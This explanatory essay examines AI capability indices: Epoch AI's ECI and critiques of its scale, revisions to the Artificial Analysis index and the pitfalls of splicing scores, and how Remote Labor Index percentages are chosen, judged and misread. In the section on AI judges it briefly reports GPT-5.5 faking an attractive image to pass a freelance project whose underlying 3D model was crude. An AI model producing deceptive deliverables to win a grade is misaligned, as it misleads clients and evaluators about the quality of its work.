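Epoch AI's method gives more weight to hard benchmarks, and it estimates difficulty from the results rather than from opinion. The extra weight is right for strong models, which get nearly full marks on the easy tests, but those easy tests are more informative about weak models.

The index can also compare models from different years. GPT-4 scored 92% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. Neither score distinguishes GPT-4 well from models of similar ability, but models whose ability falls between the levels of the two benchmarks connect them. The method could handle models from before 2023, but Epoch AI left them out because it had few results for them.

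A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test.

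Some of this agreement reflects progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even unrelated tests would show high correlations if developers had improved on all of them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The second-largest dimension accounted for much less. It separated models that were good at computer-based tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it was named "Claudiness".

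The analysis offers two explanations for the large shared dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. But if the contingent explanation is right, the ECI summarizes how much developers have improved their models across many abilities, and it would become less useful if they began to specialize. The analysis treats the existence of Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

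Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. These steps are equal in the formula because each multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, where the odds are the model's score divided by the share of marks it misses. For any ten-point gain, that factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise linearly with the ECI.

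### Whether equal steps are really equal

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no interval scale, and that the ECI only appears to provide one. He compared the ECI with IQ. Test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by definition, but nobody has shown that people who score 130 and 145 differ in intelligence by as much as people who score 85 and 100.

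On the ECI, the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumed determines how much capability a given gain in benchmark score represents. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. If the curve were a straight line, the first gain would represent more than three times as much capability as the second.

Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve partly because scores tend to level off smoothly at both ends. They also fitted a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so the data don't strongly favour either.

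Lewis concedes that this objection is relatively minor, because another curve would change some of the smaller gaps but leave the overall picture much the same. As evidence, he points out that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart showing only each model's rank would look very similar.

The check also shows that a familiar-looking chart proves little about the size of the steps, because rank is a bad measure of them. If a company released one large improvement as a hundred small ones, its last model would be a hundred places above its first instead of one, even though its last model would be just as capable either way.

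Lewis's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks around current models. Researchers want a new test to separate the models they have now and expect soon, so benchmarks change as models improve. Suppose one model scores 20% on a new benchmark and the next scores 80%. The second model is 35 points ahead on the index if the benchmark's slope is 0.08, but only 13 points ahead if the slope is 0.21. The scores on that benchmark aren't enough to determine the slope. The fit has to estimate it using other benchmarks that the same models took, and many of the older ones are already saturated.

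Item response theory can distinguish a jump in scores caused by a large improvement in models from one caused by a steep benchmark, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Lewis sees no reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all relate to capability in that way. Without the assumption, the method can still rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

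Lewis found some evidence that the instrument has changed. In the fitted index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He considers this far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the fit has handled them correctly, or the older ones may look shallow because most of the models tested on them score close to full marks.

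Ho and colleagues had tested how much their results depended on the pool by refitting the scale 100 times with random selections of benchmarks. Their estimate of yearly progress at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units in 95% of the fits, with a median of 0.54. This is good evidence that no small group of benchmarks drives the result, but it doesn't answer Lewis, because every selection was drawn from the same pool of tests designed around current models.

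He also thinks that even a flawless scale would measure the wrong thing. If every benchmark had the same slope, a ten-point gain would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on all of them, and the ECI would be an interval scale of success on benchmark questions. The relation between that success and skill at mathematics or software engineering could still have almost any shape, as long as both rose together.

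Epoch AI's use of the word "impressive" can be checked against how people react to new models, and in one case the reactions did not match the scale. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Their paper suggests that this is because people saw many intermediate models before GPT-5, or because the estimates for early models are unreliable, being based on few results. Lewis's explanation is that the distances never measured impressiveness. Public reaction is a poor measure too, so this case weakens Epoch AI's claim but does not disprove it.

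The replies to Lewis were mostly sympathetic. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another objected to his use of temperature as an example of a proper scale, because thermometers that rely on different physical effects agree only at the two points where their makers calibrate them to match. The ECI's anchors have the same limitation, since two indices could both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 but give different scores to every other model. The second commenter advised asking narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a problem that takes a skilled person a week, and continuing to check whether the measurements predict the outcome.

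A third reader asked what test could show that Lewis was wrong, and suggested refitting the index with other curves or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expected the main trends to hold in both tests. He said he would take it as strong evidence for his view if they didn't, but wouldn't take it as proof against his view if they did, because his main objection is about what the data can show at all.

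### Putting people on the scale

One way to make scores interpretable on a scale with no maximum is to mark where people would fall on it. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* took published human results on the same benchmarks and entered groups of people into the fit as if they were AI models. The scores below are in raw units, with a different zero from the paper's. GPT-5 scores 2.81 in these units.

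| Group | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

The lab got this sensible-looking order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande. With all 38, the average human scored above the domain expert. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on puzzles and common-sense questions, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, and had tested experts on advanced science. Difficulty on this scale depends on how AI models perform, so ordinary people got a lot of credit for answering questions that almost anyone can answer.

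The lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human. The average human's score was still too high, probably because nobody had given ordinary people the hard tests.

Most groups had only two to four results, so few would meet the minimum Epoch AI sets for a model. The "top performer" combines the best player of GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken, with a mathematician who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the committee's two results is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test score. The labels are also easy to misread. A reader objected that AI can't have passed the average human in any ordinary sense, because average humans still have jobs. The lab replied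 that its comparison covers only closed-ended technical questions.

The trouble with the eight benchmarks suggests that people and AI models don't fit on a single scale. In the summer of 2026, the lab built a version that gave each test-taker four ability scores instead of one and estimated how much each benchmark depended on each ability. Within a benchmark, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version that didn't allow this, but the calculation never converged.

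The lab named the four abilities based on the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering. The best models scored above every human group in science and at about the level of a skilled generalist on long tasks. On puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but were still behind experts. People scored higher than models in legacy question answering, but this means little because nobody had run those old benchmarks on recent models.

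The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did, but it was harder to estimate. The lab had only 6% of the possible results, and at first, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as less qualified people at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average human on puzzles.

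Another approach is to describe what each task requires before looking at how models do on it. The *ADELE technical blog* presents a scheme that rates tasks on 18 dimensions and then summarizes a model as a profile of its levels on those dimensions. The dimensions are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on which models have taken which tests.

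## What happens when the components change

Artificial Analysis published ten versions of its Intelligence Index in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.2 by early December, including four in September. Over that period, it replaced four of the ten benchmarks in the January version with revised or harder successors and dropped the other six. Scores from January and November therefore have the same name but are based on almost entirely different tests.

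### Why publishers replace tests

Benchmarks are most often replaced because they are saturated, meaning that the top models score close to the maximum. In January, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition coding) from its Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9% on AIME. One of the replacements was the physics benchmark CritPt, on which GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 11.6%. If AIME and CritPt each had a weight of 10%, swapping one for the other would lower GPT-5.2's total by about 8.5 points (0.1 × (96.9 − 11.6)). According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below on the new version of the index, compared with 73 on the old one.

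A model can also score high because it saw the questions during training, or because its developers tuned it to a well-known test. Private tests, which guard against this, made up about 20% of the index in June and 60% in October.

Other revisions fix mistakes. In September Artificial Analysis corrected the answer key of AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. It also raised the time limit for programs in SciCode, a scientific coding test, from 60 seconds to 300, because some correct code had been too slow to pass under the old limit.

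Finally, people start using AI for new things. The June revision put more weight on long tasks that a model carries out with tools, and the later revisions added consulting projects and office work. But good replacement tests are hard to find. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much better how to raise a score than how to design a meaningful test for the best models.

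### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

The table lists the main revisions from Artificial Analysis's version history. The weights are for agents (later renamed knowledge work), coding, science and general, in that order.

| Version | Date | Removed | Added | Weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
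| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, GDPval-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 | 34, 24, 24, 18 |
| 4.1.1 | August | Old grader models | New grader models | Unchanged |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Unchanged |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA v2, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

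The next table shows what these revisions did to particular models. Each row is one model at its highest tested effort setting.

| Model | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 61 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | – | 47 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | – | 53 | 36 | – |
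| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | 57 |

Claude Opus 4.8 took first place on May 28 with 61.4 points, 1.2 ahead of GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On June 16, Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1 of its index, on which the same model scored 56. The new version dropped IFBench, an instruction-following test that no longer separated the best models, and made three other tests harder.

The leading models kept the same order after this revision, and the gaps between them hardly changed. GPT-5.5 also lost about 5 points, as did Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored at 64.9 a week earlier.

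Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index kept the same benchmarks but updated τ³-Banking and changed the AI models that grade answers to three other tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 points at its July launch to 63 after the update (Artificial Analysis, 2026). VentureBeat reports that the company puts the index's random error at less than 1 point either way, so this routine update changed a few models' scores by more than the random error.

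The September revisions were much larger. Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, a website that charts AI progress, found that the move to version 4.3 lowered almost every score by about six points. The two tests that changed had only 15% of the weight, so a model's average mark on them had to fall by about 40 points (6 ÷ 0.15) to lower its total by six.

Any claim about a threshold can stop being true when the components change. In July, Opus 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 all scored above 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. In September, the highest score was 53, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

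Weaker models also lost more than strong ones. In Willison's August comparison, made when version 4.1.1 was current, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53, ten points behind Opus 5. By version 4.3, it was 15 points behind.

Version 5 changed the gaps even more. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Opus 5 fell from 51 to 44, the score now on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* page. Astra's lead grew from 2 points to 13, although neither model had changed. The revision removed GDPval-AA, on which Opus 5 had been first in July, and SciCode, on which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra. These removals may explain part of the change in the gap. The two new benchmarks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, together make up 30% of the index and probably explain more.

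Artificial Analysis also reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests separate models differently, so this doesn't mean that open-weight developers suddenly fell nine points further behind. The 12-point gap may still be the better estimate, because more of the new tests are private and fewer are saturated.

### A shrinking index and a growing one

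The Center for AI Safety's dashboard ranks models by their simple average score on a set of benchmarks. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, its text index used five benchmarks, covering coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text-based adventure games. Later reports describe the index as having four benchmarks, then two.

As the index shrinks from five equally weighted benchmarks to four and then two, each benchmark's weight rises from 20% to 25% and then 50%. A ten-point gain on one test therefore adds 2 points to the first version of the index and 5 to the last. The score also depends on which benchmarks remain. A model that scores 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 on the five tests averages 50, but its average on two of them could be as low as 35 or as high as 65.

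The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI now lists 59, along with scores for 264 models. Its overview gives the number of benchmarks as 41, but the list of 59 comes from the settings of the current fit.

Epoch AI can keep tests that Artificial Analysis would remove. Its pool still contains GSM8K and HellaSwag, even though the best models scored near the maximum on them years ago, because these tests help to place weaker models and hardly affect the scores of strong ones.

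The pool also contains the old and new versions of FrontierMath. If a model has been tested on both versions of a tier, the fit uses only its score on the new one. This stops Epoch AI from counting nearly the same questions twice, but it means that no model links the two versions directly, so the fit has to connect them through the other benchmarks the models were tested on.

The drawback of this flexibility is that every new result can change every score. A model's ECI may change without the model being retested, because new results for other models have changed the estimated difficulty of a benchmark it was tested on years ago. The change can be small. On the index's scale, OpenAI's o3 would score 146.7 using the estimates in Epoch AI's 2025 paper, and it scored 147.1 in a separate fit published for the index, even though the two fits used different statistical methods.

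Adding benchmarks also changes what the scale measures. The pool now includes ExploitBench, which tests hacking, and the Remote Labor Index. If the pool keeps gaining such tests faster than mathematics tests, "general capability" will depend more on practical work, and no version number will mark the change.

A model's rank isn't a stable substitute for its score. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists the model with an ECI of 160 and a rank of 21st of 240, down from 4th of 189 at its release. Most of that fall is presumably due to better models released since May.

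### How splicing creates a false slowdown

Splicing means joining scores from different versions into one series. The ten domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show what can go wrong.

Suppose a second version of the AGI Score drops the mathematics domain and the reading and writing domain, because GPT-5 already has full marks in both. In the remaining eight domains, which are worth 80 marks, GPT-4 has 17 and GPT-5 has 37, a gain of 20. Suppose also that a later model gains another 20 in those eight domains, reaching 57 out of 80, and keeps full marks in the two that were dropped.

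| Series | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Later model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 27% | 57% | 77% | 30 | 20 |
| New version throughout | 21.25% | 46.25% | 71.25% | 25 | 25 |
| Old version up to GPT-5, then new | 27% | 57% | 71.25% | 30 | 14.25 |

In the spliced series, progress appears to fall by more than half, but the new version shows two equal gains. The old version also shows some slowing, but only because scores in two domains were already at their maximum, so the later model could not improve on them.

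The top scores announced by Artificial Analysis show the same effect. Fable 5 led with 64.9 in June and Fable 5.2 with about 65 in November, which falsely makes it look as if progress stopped for five months. Opus 5, which was effectively tied with Fable 5 in July, scores only 44 on version 5, about 21 points below Fable 5.2.

Splicing scores from different versions of an index can make a gain look like a loss. Opus 5 launched with 61 points on an earlier version, and its successor, Opus 5.5, launched with 58 on version 5. Opus 5 scores 44 on version 5, so its successor is 14 points better.

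### Rescoring and linking

The most reliable way to keep scores comparable when an index's tests change is to run the old models on the new tests and replace their old scores. Artificial Analysis does this for its index. Globaia's chart of the index relies on these updated scores and shows the best score rising from about 5 in early 2023 to 53.4 on version 4.3.

Rescoring models costs money. Running Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks then in the index, on Fable 5 cost about $2,200. Opus 5 has five effort settings, and its page gives a version 5 score only for the highest. Rescoring also becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model, unless someone has kept a copy. And a test hard enough for the best new models may not separate the old ones, because they all score near zero.

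An easier method is to link the versions through a model that took both. In the example, GPT-5 scores 57% on the old version and 46.25% on the new one. Adding the 10.75-point difference to the later model's 71.25% gives an estimated old-version score of 82%. Multiplying the 71.25% by the ratio of GPT-5's old score to its new one gives 87.8%. Both estimates are too high, since rescoring gives 77%. Removing GPT-5's two best domains lowered its score more than it lowered the score of the later model, which is strong nearly everywhere.

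The choice of link model matters as much as the choice of formula. Adding the difference between GPT-4's two scores happens to give exactly 77%, while multiplying by their ratio gives 90.5%.

The real index has the same problem. Opus 5 lost 12 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Adding 12 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36 on version 4.3 gives an estimate of 48 on version 4.1.1, but it actually scored 53. Linking would have worked much better between versions 4.0 and 4.1, at least for the three leading models that each lost about 5 points. Linking is safest when the revision is modest and the link model resembles the models whose scores are being converted. Errors can add up over several revisions.

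### Anchors and frozen versions

A publisher can also fix the scores of two models and rescale each new version of the index to fit them, much as Epoch AI does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If GPT-4 stays at 27 and GPT-5 at 57, then 25 points on the new version of the AGI Score become 30 on the fixed scale, and the later model gets 87. The two equal gains stay equal, but another gain of the same size would take the next model to 117, so 100% would no longer mean that a model meets every requirement on the list.

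Fixing the anchor models' ECI scores also hides changes in their raw scores. If new results lowered GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.60 in the raw units of Epoch AI's 2025 paper but didn't change Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3, GPT-5 would still have an ECI of 150. The ECI of o3 would rise from 146.7 to 147.7.

An anchor helps make ratings comparable over time only if the publisher doesn't change it. Artificial Analysis set the rating of human experts on GDPval-AA to 1000 in June, then in September fixed a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead. The June upgrade also changed the judges and let models work for longer. Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1890 to 1638, but its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank only from 121 points to 107.

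The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to leave the index unchanged. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates in the summer of 2026 to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. By September, it had decided it couldn't wait until version 5 to update the index, because models were improving so quickly. Scores on an unchanged index are easy to compare across dates until its tests saturate. After that, the index shows a slowdown caused by the tests rather than the models, as the old version of the AGI Score does in the example.

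A publisher can avoid choosing by running two indices. Along with version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. People choosing a model today can use the Intelligence Index, and people charting capability over several years can use the Progress Index.

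## Reading a score as a count or a share

GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% is a sum of marks. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of abilities that GPT-5 has or the share of domains that it has mastered.

### What there is to count in the GPT-5 table

Hendrycks and colleagues split their ten domains into 47 separately scored abilities, such as calculus, speech recognition and reaction time. GPT-5 gets full marks for 21 of them, partial marks for 8 and none for 18.

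| What a reader might count | GPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Domains with full marks | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Domains with any marks | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Abilities with full marks | 21 of 47 | 45% |
| Abilities with any marks | 29 of 47 | 62% |
| Marks | 57 of 100 | 57% |

Only the last row, which counts marks, gives 57%. Marks exist only within the scoring scheme, which was designed to give 4 marks for transcribing speech and 1 for reacting to a signal. GPT-5 lost 7 marks for its seven zeros in speed and 10 for its three zeros in memory storage.

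*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the AGI definition, cites it when describing current AIs as "already capturing a substantial fraction of human-level cognitive generality". This treats the score as a share of generality, which only makes sense if generality can be divided into equal parts. The definition assigns points but doesn't show that they correspond to such parts.

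Hendrycks and colleagues are more careful in their introduction, where they write that current systems can solve "roughly half of these often-simple assessments". The table supports that statement, but not the claim that GPT-5 is 57% as intelligent as an adult or can do 57% of what an adult can do. They have published AGI Scores for two models but no people. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not anyone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. They also warn that the total "could be misleading".

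### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) bases its main score, the automation rate, on a literal count. The score is the share of 240 freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. It is hard to know what those projects represent.

Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped the categories that didn't suit a standardized test, which left 43, and advertised a job in each. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. The researchers also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use others they found online. After several rounds of checks, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

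Each project consists of a client's brief, any files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. One project is an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a web game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

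The index excludes work that requires physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. It also excludes search engine optimization, because its results take time to appear; desktop software, because evaluators couldn't view it in a web browser; and most legal work, because of concerns about personal information.

Content writing and related categories were instead excluded because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little about further progress. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs room for scores to rise, but it makes the remaining projects less representative of freelance work. Leaving out writing probably lowers the score compared with what AI would get on Upwork as a whole, while leaving out tutoring, customer service and project management probably raises it. The score doesn't show which effect is larger.

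### How people judge the work

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators assess each project, and the majority decides. They spent 11 minutes on average in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that AI work could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional.

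Many early failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent made an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed. Two judges who each rejected 97 of every 100 projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were accurate. They reviewed every pass, and two of them re-examined a sample of 50 projects and found no AI work that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

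Replacing the human judges with an AI judge can change the score substantially. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the organisation built in 2026 and adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file in the right software.

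### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The last column of the table converts each score into a number of projects.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 |

Fable 5's July score was initially 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those 218, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. Its later score of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so it apparently passed three of the remaining projects.

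The agents also had far more resources in 2026. In 2025, each attempt cost $2.34 on average, and agents in the main computer-use setup had an hour per project by default. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices.

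Some of the rise from 6 projects to 38 must therefore be due to the new setup. Better models probably mattered too, since Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though with three times the budget. Anthropic, which reported the 41.3%, gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Why 41.3% is not a share of remote work or of jobs

Descriptions of the index often present a percentage of its 240 projects as a percentage of something larger. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* summarized the first results by saying that AI agents fail at "97% of real remote work tasks". In July, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that agents could complete "16 percent of freelance jobs". Freelancers often call a single project a job, so the second description is defensible, but other readers may take "jobs" to mean employment.

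The first problem with applying 41.3% to all remote work is that most types of work aren't in the index. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many remote workers are employees with continuing duties, not freelancers with separate projects. Suppose projects like those in the index make up 40% of all remote work. An AI that can do 41.3% of them can do 16.5% of remote work if it fails at everything else, and 76.5% if it succeeds at everything else. Mazeika and colleagues say that an AI that scores 100% could still do worse than people on untested work.

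The score also counts every project equally, however much work it involves. The most expensive project cost $22,500, about 16% of the set's total value, but completing it would add only 0.4 percentage points to an agent's automation rate. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 out of $143,991.

Getting from projects to jobs requires another assumption, about how the projects an AI can do are spread across workers. If ten freelancers have ten projects each and an AI can do 40 of the 100, the automation rate is 40% no matter whose projects those are. If the AI can do everything that four of the freelancers do, it could replace those four. If it can do four of each person's projects, it can't fully replace anyone, though clients might need fewer freelancers. The rate also leaves out finding clients, discussing what they want,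 and making changes after they see the first version.

A client also doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will do well. Someone has to check the work and, if it isn't good enough, redo it or pay a professional to redo it. But a project that the index counts as a failure may need only an hour of repairs, which would save a professional most of the work.

In an index that gives partial credit, a percentage is the share of the marking scheme that a model satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but this does not mean that Epoch AI could hand over 65% of the work to them. Hong later reported on newer models, none of which met the organisation's standard for an employee.

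### Percentages of an unstated whole

A percentage's reference class is the set of things it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues studied what happens when nobody states the reference class. They asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means, using both open and multiple-choice questions.

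Meteorologists use "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. New York was the only city where a majority gave that answer. In all four European cities, people rated it the least appropriate of the choices. They preferred the idea that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area. People understood the number but disagreed about whether it was a percentage of days, hours or land.

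Readers could also mistake "57% of AGI" for a share of abilities, of human intelligence or of the time needed to build AGI. An RLI score is a share of projects, but readers may take it as a share of hours, jobs or the whole remote economy.

People can misjudge a number even when they know what it is out of. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death are. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

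In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein found a similar effect with real money. Participants could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. They often chose a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 over one with 1 out of 10. Some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

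These experiments tested people on weather, disease and jelly beans, not AI scores, so they are evidence only by analogy. If the effect carries over, "AI completes 99 professional projects" will sound more impressive than "AI completes 41% of a set of 240", and few readers of either headline will ask how the researchers chose the 240 projects.

### Whether "halfway" means anything

The phrase "57% of the way to AGI" treats the score as a distance, but nobody set the marks in the AGI Score according to how hard they would be for AI developers to gain. The last 43 marks could therefore take far more work than the first 57, or far less. One could defend the phrase by comparing marks to credits towards a degree, since Hendrycks and colleagues define 100% as AGI and a student with 57 of the 100 credits required is 57% of the way to graduating. But universities try to set credits so that each takes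 roughly the same amount of study.

Some critics of benchmarks argue that this problem affects nearly every collection of tasks. Whoever assembles the collection decides how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, so a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. A calculator could score 57% on a test with 57 sums and 43 unsolved research problems, but that wouldn't mean it had more than half of a mathematician's ability.

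Gains are just as hard to interpret. If a model's score on a set of 300 mathematics problems rises by 20 percentage points, the model has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 needed. Someone has to look at the problems to find out, because the percentage is the same in both cases.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this. If designers aim their tests at the same models, twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about three independent pieces of evidence. This is why the critics are also sceptical of fitted scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

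They make an exception for measurements that already have a meaningful unit, such as the money an agent earns or the time people save by using AI. Another example is a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They also have fewer objections to Elo ratings, whose unit comes from winning and losing, and to collections that try to sample a defined body of work, such as OpenAI's GDPval.

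However, a natural unit such as hours doesn't guarantee a good measure. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the RLI, but the projects were too varied for human working time to measure their difficulty for AI. Time horizons require projects that take people longer to be harder for AI, yet success rates stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased. Models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

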